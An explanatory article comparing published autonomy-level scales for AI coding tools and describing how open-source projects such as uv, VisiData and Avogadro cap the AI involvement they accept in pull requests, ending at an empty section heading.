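# Levels of Autonomy for AI in Software Engineering, and How a Project Can Cap the Level It Allows

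## What an autonomy level is, and why projects limit it

An autonomy level is a step on a scale that grades how much an AI tool does without human direction or checking. In software development, tools range from autocomplete, which suggests the rest of a line while a programmer types, to agents that find a problem, write the code to fix it and submit it unsupervised. Several published scales number these levels, much as the car industry numbers levels of driving automation. Some open-source projects, whose code anyone may read, copy and propose changes to, now cap the autonomy level they accept in contributions.

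### How a fix gets into a project

Suppose a free program for viewing tables of data crashes whenever someone opens an empty file. A user reports the crash as an *issue*, an entry in the project's public list of bugs and requests. The project keeps its code in a *repository*, a folder of files and a record of every change to them. A second person, the *contributor*, reads the issue and decides to fix it. She copies the repository to her computer, finds the function that reads files, and sees that it fetches the first row without checking that there is one. She adds two lines to handle the empty case and a test that opens an empty file. Then she saves her edits as a *commit*, a recorded set of changes with her name, the date and a short message.

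The contributor can't change the project's official code herself, so she opens a *pull request*, which proposes her change to the project's *maintainers*, the people who decide what goes in. One of them reads the changed lines, runs the tests and perhaps asks why she chose to show an empty table instead of an error message. He can close the pull request without accepting it, but if her answer satisfies him, he *merges* it, which adds her change to the official code, and the next release includes the fix.

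Merging also shifts responsibility from the contributor to the maintainer. If the two lines break something else a year later, the contributor may no longer be around, and the maintainer will have to work out what they were for. The maintainers of uv, a widely used tool for installing Python packages, accept this responsibility in a policy quoted in *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (Hora and Robbes, 2026): "we are responsible for any code we merge and release."

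### The same fix with four kinds of tool

Autocomplete changes very little of this. The contributor still picks the issue and finds the faulty function. As she types the missing check, the tool suggests the next few words or the rest of the line, and she accepts each suggestion or keeps typing. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2025) rates the autonomy of such tools as "none".

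A chatbot writes more of the code. The contributor pastes the function and the error message into a chat window, asks for a fix and copies the answer back into her file. Li and colleagues call this low autonomy, because the model produces a whole function in one go and then stops. The chatbot never runs the code inside the project here, so any testing is left to the contributor, who may paste the code in without testing or even reading it.

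A coding agent is an AI system that plans changes, edits files, and runs commands and tests in a loop. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) describes how the loop works. A program around the language model, called the harness, sends the model a description of the task. The model replies with a request to use a tool, for instance to open a file or run the tests. The harness carries out the request, adds the result to the conversation and queries the model again, until a reply marks the task as complete. To fix the empty-file crash, the agent might search for the function, add the check, run the tests, get a failure because another function expects at least one column, and edit that function too. A contributor who supervises the agent can set the harness to require her approval before each edit or command. At the end, she reads the changes and either opens the pull request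 herself or tells the agent to open it.

An unattended agent is a coding agent that submits work without a person approving the submission. For example, someone tells it to look through the open issues of popular repositories and leaves it running. It finds the empty-file issue, edits the function, runs the tests and opens the pull request from that person's account. The maintainer is the first person to read the two new lines.

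| Tool | Who chose the task | Who wrote the code | Who checked it before submission | Who submitted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | Contributor | Contributor and tool together | Contributor, line by line | Contributor |
| Chatbot, code pasted in | Contributor | Chatbot | Contributor, if anyone | Contributor |
| Supervised coding agent | Contributor | Agent | Agent, by running tests; then contributor | Contributor, or agent with her approval |
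| Unattended agent | Agent, under a standing instruction | Agent | Agent only | Agent |

The columns can vary independently. A contributor may pick the issue herself, hand it to an agent and let the agent submit whatever it produces. That agent is unattended, even though it didn't choose the issue. A ranking of tools is also only a rough ranking of human attention, because someone who pastes in a chatbot's answer unread has checked less than someone who carefully supervises an agent.

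The product's name doesn't determine the autonomy level either. Robbes and colleagues point out that developers run the same coding agents in very different ways, from approving every action by hand to setting the harness to accept all of them. An autonomy level therefore describes how someone used a tool for one contribution. The maintainer may not be able to tell the level from the code, since the two lines that fix the crash could be identical in all four cases.

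### A cap, a ban and a quality rule

A cap sets a limit somewhere on this range. The maintainers of uv set theirs just below the unattended agent. They support the use of AI for coding but require a human in the loop, meaning a person who reviews and answers for AI output before submitting it, and they add, "We do not allow autonomous agents." Their rule is a cap even though it has no number, because it allows AI help only up to a certain degree of independence.

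A project that bans AI does not need a scale of autonomy levels. The maintainers of PostgREST, a program that puts a web interface on a database, forbid any content created with the help of AI tools. Read literally, the rule excludes the crash fix even if autocomplete finished just one line of it.

A project can judge a patch only on its quality, whatever tools were used to write it. The maintainers of ClickHouse, a database, come close to this view. In the policy that Hora and Robbes quote, they treat AI as an ordinary tool, like a code editor or a keyboard, and don't require contributors to disclose its use. The Rust compiler team has moved to let reviewers reject burdensome pull requests outright, regardless of who or what wrote them.

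A cap on autonomy can exclude good code. If an unattended agent submitted a correct, well-tested fix for the empty-file crash, a project that judged only quality would merge it, but under uv's rule the maintainers would reject it. They would welcome the same two lines from a contributor who had used the same agent and understood the result. A sloppy patch that a person typed by hand would pass any cap or AI ban, so only a quality rule gives grounds to refuse it. A project can have both a cap and a quality rule, and uv's maintainers also say that they hold every contribution to a high bar.

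Real policies don't always fit these categories. Hora and Robbes sorted 118 policies and put 26 under "AI is discouraged", but some of the 26 are closer to low caps than to bans. The maintainers of Typst, a typesetting system, refuse contributions "that were implemented by an AI model", which seems to allow autocomplete. The maintainers of NewPipe, a video app, generally prohibit generative AI for new features and larger code changes, so their limit depends on how much of the work the AI did.

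Only a minority of AI policies ban AI outright. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, classified 281 policies, mostly from GitHub's 2,000 most popular repositories. Of these policies, 14.9 percent forbid AI in code contributions and 83.3 percent permit or encourage it. 67.3 percent demand a high level of human involvement, such as review, understanding or testing by a person. This rules out unattended agents, so most of these projects in effect cap the level of autonomy. However, the search found a policy in only 245 of the 2,000 repositories, about one in eight.

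### The basic problem

AI has made code changes much easier to produce, but it has not made them equally easier to review. In *Beyond code generation*, a GitHub guide to its own AI tools, Liffen and Holleran (2026) write, "Writing code got faster. The work around it didn't." Open-source reviewers are often volunteers, and Hora and colleagues describe how reviewers used to rely on contributors putting in enough effort to make up for the attention a review took. With an agent, a contributor can quickly create more review work than their own effort makes up for. Li and colleagues found one developer who submitted 164 pull requests with an agent in three days of 2025, all of which needed review, compared with 176 without an agent over three years. Maintainers call the worst AI-generated submissions AI slop, meaning low-quality output that someone submits with little checking. A cap is an attempt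 to make sure that a person has given a change some attention before a maintainer has to.

### How common coding agents are

Both policy surveys cite the same figures for coding agent adoption on GitHub, close to 30 percent of projects overall and 76 percent of new ones. These figures come from one research team, and each is the upper end of a range.

The overall figure comes from a measurement by Robbes and colleagues on 21 February 2026. They searched for traces of coding agents in 128,018 projects with at least 10 stars (roughly, public bookmarks), 100 commits and 5,000 lines of code. Some traces are files, such as AGENTS.md, which agents read for a project's rules. Others are lines in commit messages that name an agent as co-author, or characteristic labels on pull requests. The team found agent files, or settings that mention them, in 15,467 projects and traces only in commits or pull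 requests in another 12,951, which together make up 22.2 percent of the projects.

The estimate of "close to 30 percent" relies on extrapolation. Only 61.03 percent of the projects with agent files also had visible agent commits. If the commit search misses the same share of projects without agent files, the 12,951 it found represent about 21,220 (12,951 divided by 0.6103). That would raise the total to about 36,687 projects, or 28.66 percent. Robbes and colleagues call this a very rough approximation, and the lower figure, which excludes the extrapolation, is safer to quote.

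In April 2026, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues ran the same search on 12,794 new projects, all begun after 29 August 2025. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026) reports traces of coding agents in 71.83 percent of them, and the same extrapolation gave 76.15 percent. By then, the older projects had reached 26 to 33 percent. The team's earlier paper, *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026), gave an estimate of 15 to 19 percent for mid-October 2025.

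The figure may be too high for new projects in general. A repository that collects 100 commits within a few months is unusually busy, and agents make repositories busier, so the entry requirement may favour projects that use them. Undetected use lowers the figure, since developers can switch off the traces that agents leave. Robbes and colleagues suspect that many do. In the new projects, the median commit that looked human-written added 29 lines, against 10 in the older ones, and they find it implausible that people had suddenly begun to write so much more. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), a census of more than 180 million repositories, found that searches of commits and searches of pull requests turn up almost entirely different agents, so any count that relies on one kind of trace will miss much of the agent use.

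These studies count a project as an adopter if it shows a single trace of an agent, so they reveal little about how much of the incoming work agents produce. The share of pull requests that agents draft is a better measure. GitHub's *Octoverse* (2026), the company's annual count of activity on its site, found that more than 40 percent of pull requests in September 2026 began with an agent's first draft, up from 17 percent in March. The September share came to 110 million pull requests. This is a minimum, because GitHub counts only the agents it can detect (Rojas, *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*, 2026). The report's totals generally cover both private and public repositories (EconoTimes, *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests*, 2026), whereas *State of the Coding Agent Market*, by the research site Amplifying, sampled 1,805 recent public pull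 requests and found a visible agent mark on 21 percent.

Established projects see far less declared AI work. *a year of ai disclosure in critical packages* (2026) covers 5,682 repositories behind the packages that other software depends on most. Over the year to 29 July 2026, 2.93 percent of their commits carried an explicit sign of AI involvement, but the monthly rate rose elevenfold, from 0.48 percent in August 2025 to 5.32 percent in July 2026. These numbers are probably lower than GitHub's for several reasons. Contributors to such projects may use agents less or not disclose them, and many of the pull requests in GitHub's total must come from people running agents on their own code, where no outside maintainer has to review the work.

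All of these counts show only that an agent took part. A co-author line in a commit looks the same whether the contributor read every changed line or left the agent unattended, so the counts do not show how many contributions come from unattended agents.

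## Choosing a scale: what the published levels measure

Before a project can cap the autonomy level, its maintainers need to choose a scale. Companies, researchers and individual programmers have published scales, but these measure different things. A rule such as "nothing above level 3" can therefore allow a contribution under one scale and exclude it under another.

### Undersea robots and cars

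Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied how people remotely operate undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms. They described ten ways to divide a decision between the operator and the computer. *Autonomy and Unmanned Vehicles Augmented Reactive Mission-Motion Planning Architecture for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) briefly restates the scale. At level 1 the operator does everything. At levels 2 to 4 the computer suggests some options, narrows them down and then proposes a single action. At level 5 it carries out that action if the operator approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the operator objects within a limited time. At level 7 it acts first and reports to the operator afterwards, at level 8 it reports only on request, and at level 10 it ignores the operator.

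A coding agent that waits for approval before each edit works at level 5 on this scale, and at level 7 if the user lets it make every edit unasked. The scale captures that difference well because it deals with one decision at a time, but it is less suited to a whole contribution. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, objects that the list has only one dimension, which suggests that more automation must mean less human control, whereas he wants a high degree of both. None of the ten levels describes a contributor who lets an agent write all the code and then reads and tests every line, although she comes close to the combination he wants.

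The driving levels are better known. The table below follows *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a revision of standard J3016, which the engineering association SAE International first issued in 2014.

| Level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road | Who takes over when the system can't go on | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | No system in use |
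| 1 | Driver and system, one task each | Driver | Driver | Limited conditions |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver | Limited conditions |
| 3 | System | System | A person who stands ready | Limited conditions |
| 4 | System | System | System | Limited conditions |
| 5 | System | System | System | Anywhere a typical driver could go |

At level 2 the car steers and controls its own speed, but the driver has to watch the road the whole time and react to whatever the system misses. At level 3 the system watches the road. The person may look away, but must take over when the system requests it or when something in the car obviously breaks. At level 4 nobody has to be ready to take over. If the motorway ends and the person in the driver's seat is asleep, the car stops safely on its own. Level 5 removes the limits on where the system works.

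The people who wrote the standard care most about the line between levels 2 and 3. One of them told Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021) that they had tried to make it "a very bright line", and that there is no such thing as "Level 2-Plus".

A car's level depends on different things at different points of the scale. Up to level 2 it depends on who moves the car, at level 3 on who watches, at level 4 on who takes over, and at level 5 on where the system works. SAE International partly acknowledges this, saying that the conditions in which a system works are independent of how it shares the driving with a person, and that the standard merges the two "for simplicity". An accurate description of a system at levels 1 to 4 therefore has to give its operating conditions as well as its level.

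### Four scales for software

Four of the software scales run from 0 to 5 and are explicitly modelled on the driving levels. Sourcegraph, which makes the coding assistant Cody, set out one in *How we’re thinking about the levels of code AI*. Neubig, in *Levels of Autonomy in AI-enhanced Software Engineering*, adapted the driving levels for All Hands AI, the company behind the open-source agent OpenHands (formerly OpenDevin). Dan Shapiro published his levels in January 2026, and Willison (2026) summarises them in *The Five Levels*. Researchers Hassan, Li and colleagues (2025) set out the fourth scale in *Agentic Software Engineering*.

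| Level | Sourcegraph | Neubig (OpenHands) | Shapiro | Hassan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No AI | No AI | Autocomplete, or snippets pasted from a chatbot | No AI |
| 1 | AI completes lines or blocks | AI completes the code at the cursor | AI writes unimportant pieces, and a person reviews all of them | AI predicts the next few words |
| 2 | AI writes longer code in one operation, and a person reviews all of it | AI also edits existing code | Person and AI program as a pair, and the person reviews every line | AI writes a block of code from a description |
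| 3 | AI works through many steps, and a person reviews the final result | AI does whole tasks of one kind, such as writing tests | AI writes most of the code, and the person becomes a full-time reviewer | AI turns a technical goal into a plan of code changes |
| 4 | AI does harder tasks, and nobody has to review the result | AI does every kind of task, and a person closely checks the product | The person works on specifications and plans, and agents do the rest | AI turns a broad mandate in one field into goals |
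| 5 | AI sets its own goals | AI works in all conditions without human input | Specifications go in, software comes out, and nobody reads the code | AI does the same in any field |

Sourcegraph's levels are meant to describe what tools can do, and the company hopes buyers will use them to see through vendors' exaggerated claims. A tool has to master each level before it can reach the next. The definitions also include a role for people. Up to level 2, a person starts each operation and reviews the result. At level 3, the person sets an objective, such as adding a field to user profiles, and gives a "high-level review" only to the final code. At level 4, the tasks get harder and the review disappears, so the scale has no obvious place for a tool that does only easy tasks but whose output nobody reviews.

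Neubig's scale mostly grades the range of tasks a tool can do. His level 3 tools each do one kind of job, such as writing unit tests or documentation, "with little to no human supervision". A level 4 agent can do all kinds of development work but makes mistakes, so he considers close supervision of the final product crucial. Supervision therefore increases from level 3 to level 4. A project that capped contributions at level 3 to make sure a person had checked them would allow tools that Neubig describes as nearly unsupervised and exclude agents whose work he wants people to review carefully.

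Shapiro's levels describe the programmer's job more than the tool. Phoenix, in *The Five Levels Are Gated by Verification, Not Intelligence*, adds detail to Willison's summary. At level 3, the programmer has stopped writing code and manages several agents at once, and "your life is diffs" (displays of changed lines). At level 4, the programmer writes a specification, leaves for 12 hours and then checks whether the tests pass. Shapiro calls level 5 the dark factory, after robot factories that need no lights. Willison visited a small team already working at this level, later identified as StrongDM's, where nobody ever looked at the code. The team put its effort into tests and simulations that would show whether the software worked.

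Hassan and colleagues grade AI by how broad an instruction it can turn into work. At level 2, a person has already planned the change and describes, for example, a function. At level 3, the instruction is a technical goal such as "add a caching layer", and the agent works out which files to change. A level 4 system would start from a mandate like "ensure the reliability of the payment service" and set the goals itself. The definitions don't cover whether anyone reads the result, although the accompanying comparisons to driving do include supervision.

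These differences show up when the scales classify the same product. Shapiro puts GitHub Copilot, which started as an autocomplete tool, at level 0, Sourcegraph and Neubig put it at level 1, and Hassan and colleagues put it at level 2. Neubig puts the agent Devin at level 4, whereas Hassan and colleagues say it aims for level 3. The scales also don't share a number for programming without AI, since Shapiro's level 0 already includes AI autocomplete and his scale has no level for a programmer who uses none.

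### Scales built on roles and authority

Some researchers have moved from describing tools to describing the user's role. The five levels in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describe the user as an operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of how people define and measure agents, distinguishes scales based on the user's role from those based on the agent's task performance and those based on the agent's role.

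The paper describes one agent at all five levels, with the same model, tools and request for a report on the economic impact of generative AI, to show that these roles don't depend on how capable the agent is. At level 1, the user plans the research and the agent offers search queries and summaries. At level 2, the agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the work, though the user can take over the agent's part at any time. At level 3, the agent leads and regularly asks which topics to explore, while the user comments but may have no way to take control. At level 4, the agent asks only when it needs a password, gets stuck or wants approval for an important step. At level 5, the agent writes the report alone, and the user can only read a log or switch the agent off.

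This scale is closer to what a maintainer wants to know. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which grades the risk of agents that organisations build for themselves, uses the same five levels. But the approver level is too broad for a cap on contributions, because it covers both a person who studies each request and one who clicks "yes" without reading. Feng and colleagues call the second habit "meaningless rubber stamping" and list it as an open problem.

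The proposed test for assigning a level is also hard to reconcile with the claim that autonomy is separate from capability. An evaluator would first run the agent without help, then gradually add human involvement until the agent's success rate passes a threshold. An agent that passes alone gets level 5. A more capable agent would therefore tend to get a higher level, even if its developers had designed it to consult the user constantly.

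Choosing a scale is difficult partly because papers define "autonomy" differently. Feng and colleagues define it as the extent to which an agent is designed to work without user involvement. Hassan and colleagues define it as the capacity to set one's own goals, and use "agency" for the capacity to carry out a plan towards a given goal. An agent that fixes an assigned bug overnight without supervision has a lot of autonomy by the first definition but little by the second.

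A newer scale grades what an agent has authority to do. Hasan, Kulonen and colleagues (2026), in *An Autonomy-Aware Metamodel for Human-AI Collaboration in Software Engineering*, distinguish four kinds of authority: to carry out a task, to split it into sub-tasks, to start tasks, and to change how the work is organised, including who takes part. Their levels run from AL0 to AL4:

- AL0: the AI has none of the four.
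- AL1: it may make suggestions, but a person or another AI has to produce the actual work.
- AL2: it may carry out tasks that someone assigns.
- AL3: it may also split its task and start sub-tasks within it, while people approve critical decisions.
- AL4: it may also start new tasks and reorganise the collaboration, under general human oversight.

The level belongs to a situation, not to a product. Hasan and colleagues express this as a formula:

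AutonomyLevel = f(Task, Context, CollaborationPattern)

Here the context includes regulation and the phase of development, and the collaboration pattern covers how participants coordinate and who makes decisions. The *f* means only that the same agent can have a different level when any of the three changes; it is not a calculation. This fits open-source contributions well, since an agent might have AL3 for fixing documentation and AL1 for security code in the same project.

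The scale's weak point is task initiation. Hasan and colleagues define this as the authority to start new tasks without an outside trigger, but at AL3 the agent may start only sub-tasks of the job it already has. A typical coding agent plans its own steps once someone gives it a job, so it fits the description of AL3 but not the definition of task initiation. The scale also lacks a step for human review of finished work. Hasan and colleagues describe the work as a vision, and so far they have worked through only one example on paper, a tool that drafts software requirements.

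### One job on every scale

The differences are easier to see with a single contribution. Suppose the contributor from the earlier example gives a coding agent one instruction, "fix the crash when someone opens an empty file". The agent edits and tests the code without asking her anything. She skims the changed lines for a minute or two and approves the pull request. The last column of the table shows what happens to the level if the agent opens the pull request itself and she never looks at the changes. Some placements are judgement calls because the definitions don't quite fit.

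| Scale | Level | Why | If she never looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank | 7 for the edits, 5 for the submission | The agent edits without asking but submits only with approval | 7 or higher for both |
| Sourcegraph | 3 | Many steps towards an objective, then a high-level review | 3 or 4 |
| Neubig (OpenHands) | 4 | A general-purpose agent handles the issue from start to finish | 4 |
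| Shapiro | 3 or 4 | A skim is less than full-time review and more than a look at the test results | 5 |
| Hassan and colleagues | 3 | The agent turns a technical goal into code changes | 3 |
| Feng and colleagues | 4 | The user only approves | 4 or 5 |
| AL0 to AL4 | AL3 | The agent splits the job and carries out the parts | AL3 |
| VisiData | 8 | A person gives it a few minutes of review | 9 |

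The last row comes from Pwanson's *Using AI to Contribute to Open Source*, which sets out an eleven-step scale for contributions to VisiData, a program for exploring data.

If a project announced that it accepts contributions "up to level 3", the skimmed fix would be allowed under Sourcegraph's scale, Hassan and colleagues' scale and the AL levels. It would exceed the limit on the scales of Neubig, Feng and VisiData. Under Shapiro's scale, the contributor and the maintainer could disagree about whether a skim counts as a review.

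Even the scales that rate the same work at level 3 do so for different reasons. Sourcegraph's level 3 requires a person to review the final code, while Hassan and colleagues require only that the agent started from a goal rather than a planned change. Other scales use level 3 for different kinds of work. For Neubig it is a tool that only writes tests, for Feng and colleagues an agent that keeps consulting its user, and for VisiData a person who wrote the code and pasted in a few more complicated pieces from a chatbot.

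The published levels measure at least five variables. Neubig's scale grades the tool's capability, and Sourcegraph's does so in part. Shapiro's scale takes into account how much of the code AI wrote, and by level 3 the person writes none. Sourcegraph's levels 3 and 4 differ in human review. Human understanding is a separate variable from review, because someone can read every line without seeing why the fix works. VisiData has separate levels for contributors who understand the code completely and those who understand most of it. Who starts the work is a factor in Sourcegraph's level 5 and in the AL levels. Because these variables can change independently, the table has no column of level numbers that is consistent across the scales.

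Most of the AI policies described earlier require substantial human involvement, so their scale has to distinguish contributions that a person checked from those that nobody checked. Two of the scales in the table don't make this distinction. The job stays at level 3 on Hassan and colleagues' scale and at level 4 on Neubig's, whether or not a person checks the work. The AL scale is of little help because the agent's four kinds of authority are the same in both cases, although AL3 does assume that a person approves critical decisions.

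Sourcegraph's scale leaves open who reviews the AI's work. In its example of level 3, an AI finds a bug, fixes it and submits a pull request "for review by a human". In a company, that human is probably a colleague who wanted the fix, but in an open-source project it could be a maintainer who has never heard of the contributor. An unattended agent that sends its work to strangers would then qualify as level 3, "supervised automation", with the maintainer as the supervisor. A cap is meant to prevent such unattended submissions, so any scale that an open-source project borrows has to specify that the contributor reviews the work before submitting it.

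### Where the driving comparison fails

A car's level is a property of its design. According to SAE International, no set of tests can establish the level of a driving feature, so the manufacturer assigns one to express the roles it intends for the system and the person. The level doesn't change with what the person does. Someone who falls asleep at the wheel of a level 3 car can't take over when needed, but is still using a level 3 feature.

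The driving standard's approach doesn't suit a cap on contributions, because the maintainer wants to know whether the contributor was paying attention. Two people may use the same agent with the same settings, but only one of them reads the result. Their contributions are very different for the maintainer, yet the standard's logic would give both the same level because the tool and the intended role of its user are the same.

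One argument for the comparison is that the driving levels apply to features, not to whole cars. One car may have level 1 cruise control, a level 2 motorway assistant, a level 3 system for traffic jams and level 4 parking. *Unsafe At Any Level* (2020), a critique of the levels as a basis for design and regulation, highlights both this rule and the one about assigned levels. By the same rule, each approval setting of a coding agent could have its own level. But the settings only control what happens while the agent runs, and nothing in the tool makes the contributor read the changes afterwards.

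The timing of supervision also differs. A driver has to watch while the car is moving, because checking afterwards is too late. A contributor can leave an agent to work all night and read everything in the morning, before it reaches anyone else. Her review may be as good as approving each edit, and possibly better, since she sees the whole change. A scale that grades supervision during the run would assign her contribution a high autonomy level even though she has checked it thoroughly.

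How much independence makes sense also depends on the codebase. Phoenix reports that, in the same week and with the same model, he works at Shapiro's level 4 on his own code, where strict automatic checks catch most mistakes, but at level 2 on a client's old code with unreliable tests. He concludes that the level is "a property of the repository". This is one person's experience, and it concerns the level at which he can work safely; a careless contributor could still leave an agent alone with badly tested code. But it fits the driving standard, in which a level 4 system may work only on certain roads.

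Finally, a cap requires ordered levels, because "no higher than level 3" makes sense only if level 4 has more of something than level 3. SAE International describes its levels as "nominal, rather than ordinal" and says that the numbers are not a ranking of systems by merit, sophistication or order of deployment. Sourcegraph's levels are ordered by capability, but a maintainer has no reason to refuse a contribution just because it was made with a more capable tool.

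Still, people need some shared way to talk about these tools. *A Unified Taxonomy for Automated Vehicles* (2023) reports criticism of the driving levels for ambiguity and misuse, and proposes a different classification. But it also finds that the levels have been useful in discussions and that no alternative had gained as much acceptance. Shapiro had the same benefit in mind. A second blog post titled *The Five Levels* quotes him recalling that the driving levels gave everyone a common language for where things stood and where they were going.

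A cap needs a more precise definition of each level than conversation does, because it determines whether someone's work is accepted, and the contributor and the maintainer have to reach the same answer without discussing it first. In conversation a rough idea is usually enough, and someone who says "I'm at about level 3" in Shapiro's sense tells another programmer a good deal. For the driving levels, one organisation maintains the definitions and publishes dated revisions. No comparable body does this for coding, so "level 3" means little outside a project unless the scale is named.

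### What a project needs from a scale

A usable scale describes steps the contributor can observe. Contributors know whether they read every changed line, whether they ran the program, and whether they or the agent opened the pull request. They can judge much less reliably whether the AI was a "junior developer" or a "collaborator", or whether their understanding was complete.

Even specialists find some aspects of autonomy hard to grade. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025), three researchers read the source code of ten applications built with AutoGen, a framework for AI agents, and rated five attributes of each. The paper measures their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Kappa was 0.65 for how the application kept a person in the loop, but 0.30 for what actions it could take. Ten applications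 are a small sample, and rating an application isn't the same as rating a contribution. But these raters shared written criteria and could read the code, whereas contributors have to rate their own work alone, often in a hurry.

The steps should also measure one variable at a time. In *Challenges and Paths Towards AI for Software Engineering*, Gu, Jain and colleagues (2025) grade coding tasks separately by scope (how much of the codebase the AI changes), logical complexity and level of human intervention. An unattended agent that fixes the empty-file crash has high autonomy, though the task is small in scope and logically simple. When a person and a chatbot redesign the program together, the scope is large and the logic may be hard, but the autonomy is only medium. From a single number, a reader couldn't tell why a maintainer might welcome one and refuse the other.

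For a cap, the most useful variable is human checking before submission. A scale for it could have four steps:

- 0: the contributor read every changed line and tried out the change.
- 1: the contributor skimmed the changes and tried them out.
- 2: the contributor looked only at the test results.
- 3: nobody looked before the agent submitted the work.

The maintainers could then set a cap at 0, 1 or 2 without judging how capable the agent was or how much of the code it wrote. If they also care who chose the task, they can ask that separately. The scale doesn't measure whether the contributor understands the code, which a maintainer can test better by asking them a question about it.

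Finally, the numbering has to stay fixed. Writers who borrow levels often adjust them. The newsletter post *Levels of Autonomy* adapts someone else's levels to writing, shifting them so that 0 still means all-human work and adding a fifth, then does the same for a set of coding levels. Such changes are harmless in an essay, but in a policy they could make a forbidden contribution acceptable. A project that borrows a scale, as the chemistry program Avogadro borrows Shapiro's in its *AI Usage Policy*, is safer copying the numbered definitions into its own rules than linking to a page that someone else can edit. If the maintainers later need another level, they can add it at the end or publish a dated new version, so that "level 2" in an old pull request keeps its original meaning.

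## Two numbered caps in use: VisiData and Avogadro

Very few open-source projects state their cap as a number, but VisiData and Avogadro do. VisiData, a program for exploring data, has its own scale from 0 to 10 and welcomes contributions up to level 8. Avogadro, a program for drawing molecules and calculating their properties, uses Shapiro's scale and accepts only levels 0 and 1. VisiData's owner mainly wants to protect his time, while Avogadro's maintainers worry about incorrect chemistry, which largely explains why Avogadro's cap is so much lower.

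### VisiData's eleven levels

Pwanson, who owns VisiData, published the levels in early 2026, after the project had started to get more AI-generated pull requests. He isn't opposed to AI contributions and uses the coding agent Claude Code on VisiData himself, but he complains that a maintainer can spend hours trying to rescue something that took ten minutes to generate. He therefore changed the pull request form to ask contributors how much of the work came from a person and how much from AI.

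The table turns his descriptions into questions. A contributor goes down the table and takes the last level for which the answer is yes. The questions for levels 6 to 8 apply only if AI wrote most of the code.

| Level | What happened | Question that separates it from the level below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The contributor used no AI | None |
| 1 | She asked a chatbot for ideas or comments but typed all the code herself | Did she consult AI? |
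| 2 | She pasted in a little routine code, or used AI autocomplete | Does the change contain any AI-written code? |
| 3 | She pasted in something more substantial | Is a pasted piece longer than a few lines, or does it contain a loop? |
| 4 | She wrote most of the code, and an AI tool created or edited some files | Did an AI tool change files directly? |
| 5 | AI wrote most of the code, and she reviewed and understood every line | Did AI write most of the code? |
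| 6 | She directed the work but relies on tests for some details | Is there any part she doesn't understand? |
| 7 | She described what she wanted and spent a long time testing the result | Did she leave most decisions about the code to AI? |
| 8 | AI planned and did the work, and she approved it | Did she spend only a few minutes checking it? |
| 9 | She gave AI the task and then forgot about it | Did she give it no attention after that? |
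| 10 | AI started on the issue without a person telling it to | Did AI pick the issue itself? |

Pwanson admits that the line between levels 2 and 3 isn't exact. He would call pasted code non-trivial if it is more than a few lines long or contains a loop. This test is easy to apply, but it measures the code's size and shape more than its difficulty. A one-line regular expression stays at level 2, even though a mistake in it can be much harder to spot than a mistake in a simple loop.

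Any use of Claude Code or a similar agent puts a contribution at level 4 or above. If someone writes 500 lines by hand and then lets the agent fix a typo in the documentation, the contribution is at level 4, although Pwanson asks the contributor to explain that the agent's part was small.

He compares levels 5 to 8 to a career that runs from programmer to team lead, manager and executive. At level 5 the contributor has read every line with full attention and knows how the algorithm works. At level 6 she is more like a dog sled driver who trusts the dogs when she can't see the trail. She steers the work, but for some details her only evidence is that the tests pass. At level 7 she cares about the specification and the tests and doesn't consider the code itself very important. At level 8 she takes a few minutes to check that the change is small and accurately described, and runs a quick test.

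Contributors rate their own work and can easily make small mistakes. Pwanson labels his blog post about the levels as level 1, though he says he kept a very few of Claude's words. For code, level 1 requires that a person wrote every character, so under a strict reading of his scale the post would be level 2. The difference hardly matters for a blog post, or for any contribution well below the cap.

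### The rules attached to the levels

VisiData contributors must disclose AI use whenever AI produced a non-trivial amount of code or text. From level 4, they must also name the model and its version. If a bot account made the commits, they must say who operates it. At every level, a person must try the change, see it work at least minimally, and vouch for the pull request in good faith. AI-written comments need a footnote saying so. Pwanson runs his own Claude Code sessions under a separate account so that nobody mistakes the agent's words for his.

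Only bots that Pwanson has authorised for a limited job may work at levels 9 and 10. He gives Dependabot as a useful example because it proposes an update when a library the project uses has a new version. An unwelcome bot, in his example, is an agent running on OpenClaw, a program for unattended agents, with instructions to find and fix bugs in science-related projects and open pull requests. He treats uninvited work at these levels as spam. A bot should declare level 9 or 10 unless a person has specifically overridden this for that piece of work.

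Pwanson writes that he has no "rigid line" for how much AI is too much, but the invitation rule works as a cap at level 8 with an exception for approved bots. The vouching rule sets nearly the same cap, because a contributor at level 8 has at least run a quick test, while one at level 9 has seen nothing she could vouch for. A willing contributor can move from level 9 to level 8 in only a few minutes by trying out the agent's work before submitting it.

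Below the cap, the level affects how Pwanson treats a contribution. He says he will treat a level 8 pull request "much more casually and skeptically" than an equivalent one at level 2. He will be less ready to assume that the code is right, and presumably will make less effort to help fix it if it's wrong, since nobody put much effort into it. He is therefore more likely to close the level 8 pull request over a problem that he might have helped to fix in the level 2 one.

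For a maintainer with little time, this may be more useful than the cap. A cap only sorts contributions into acceptable and unacceptable, whereas most of the pull requests Pwanson handles will probably fall between levels 2 and 8. Contributors do have a reason to understate the level, and he warns that he will probably dismiss a supposed level 0 or 1 contribution that shows obvious signs of AI.

### Three pull requests, rated

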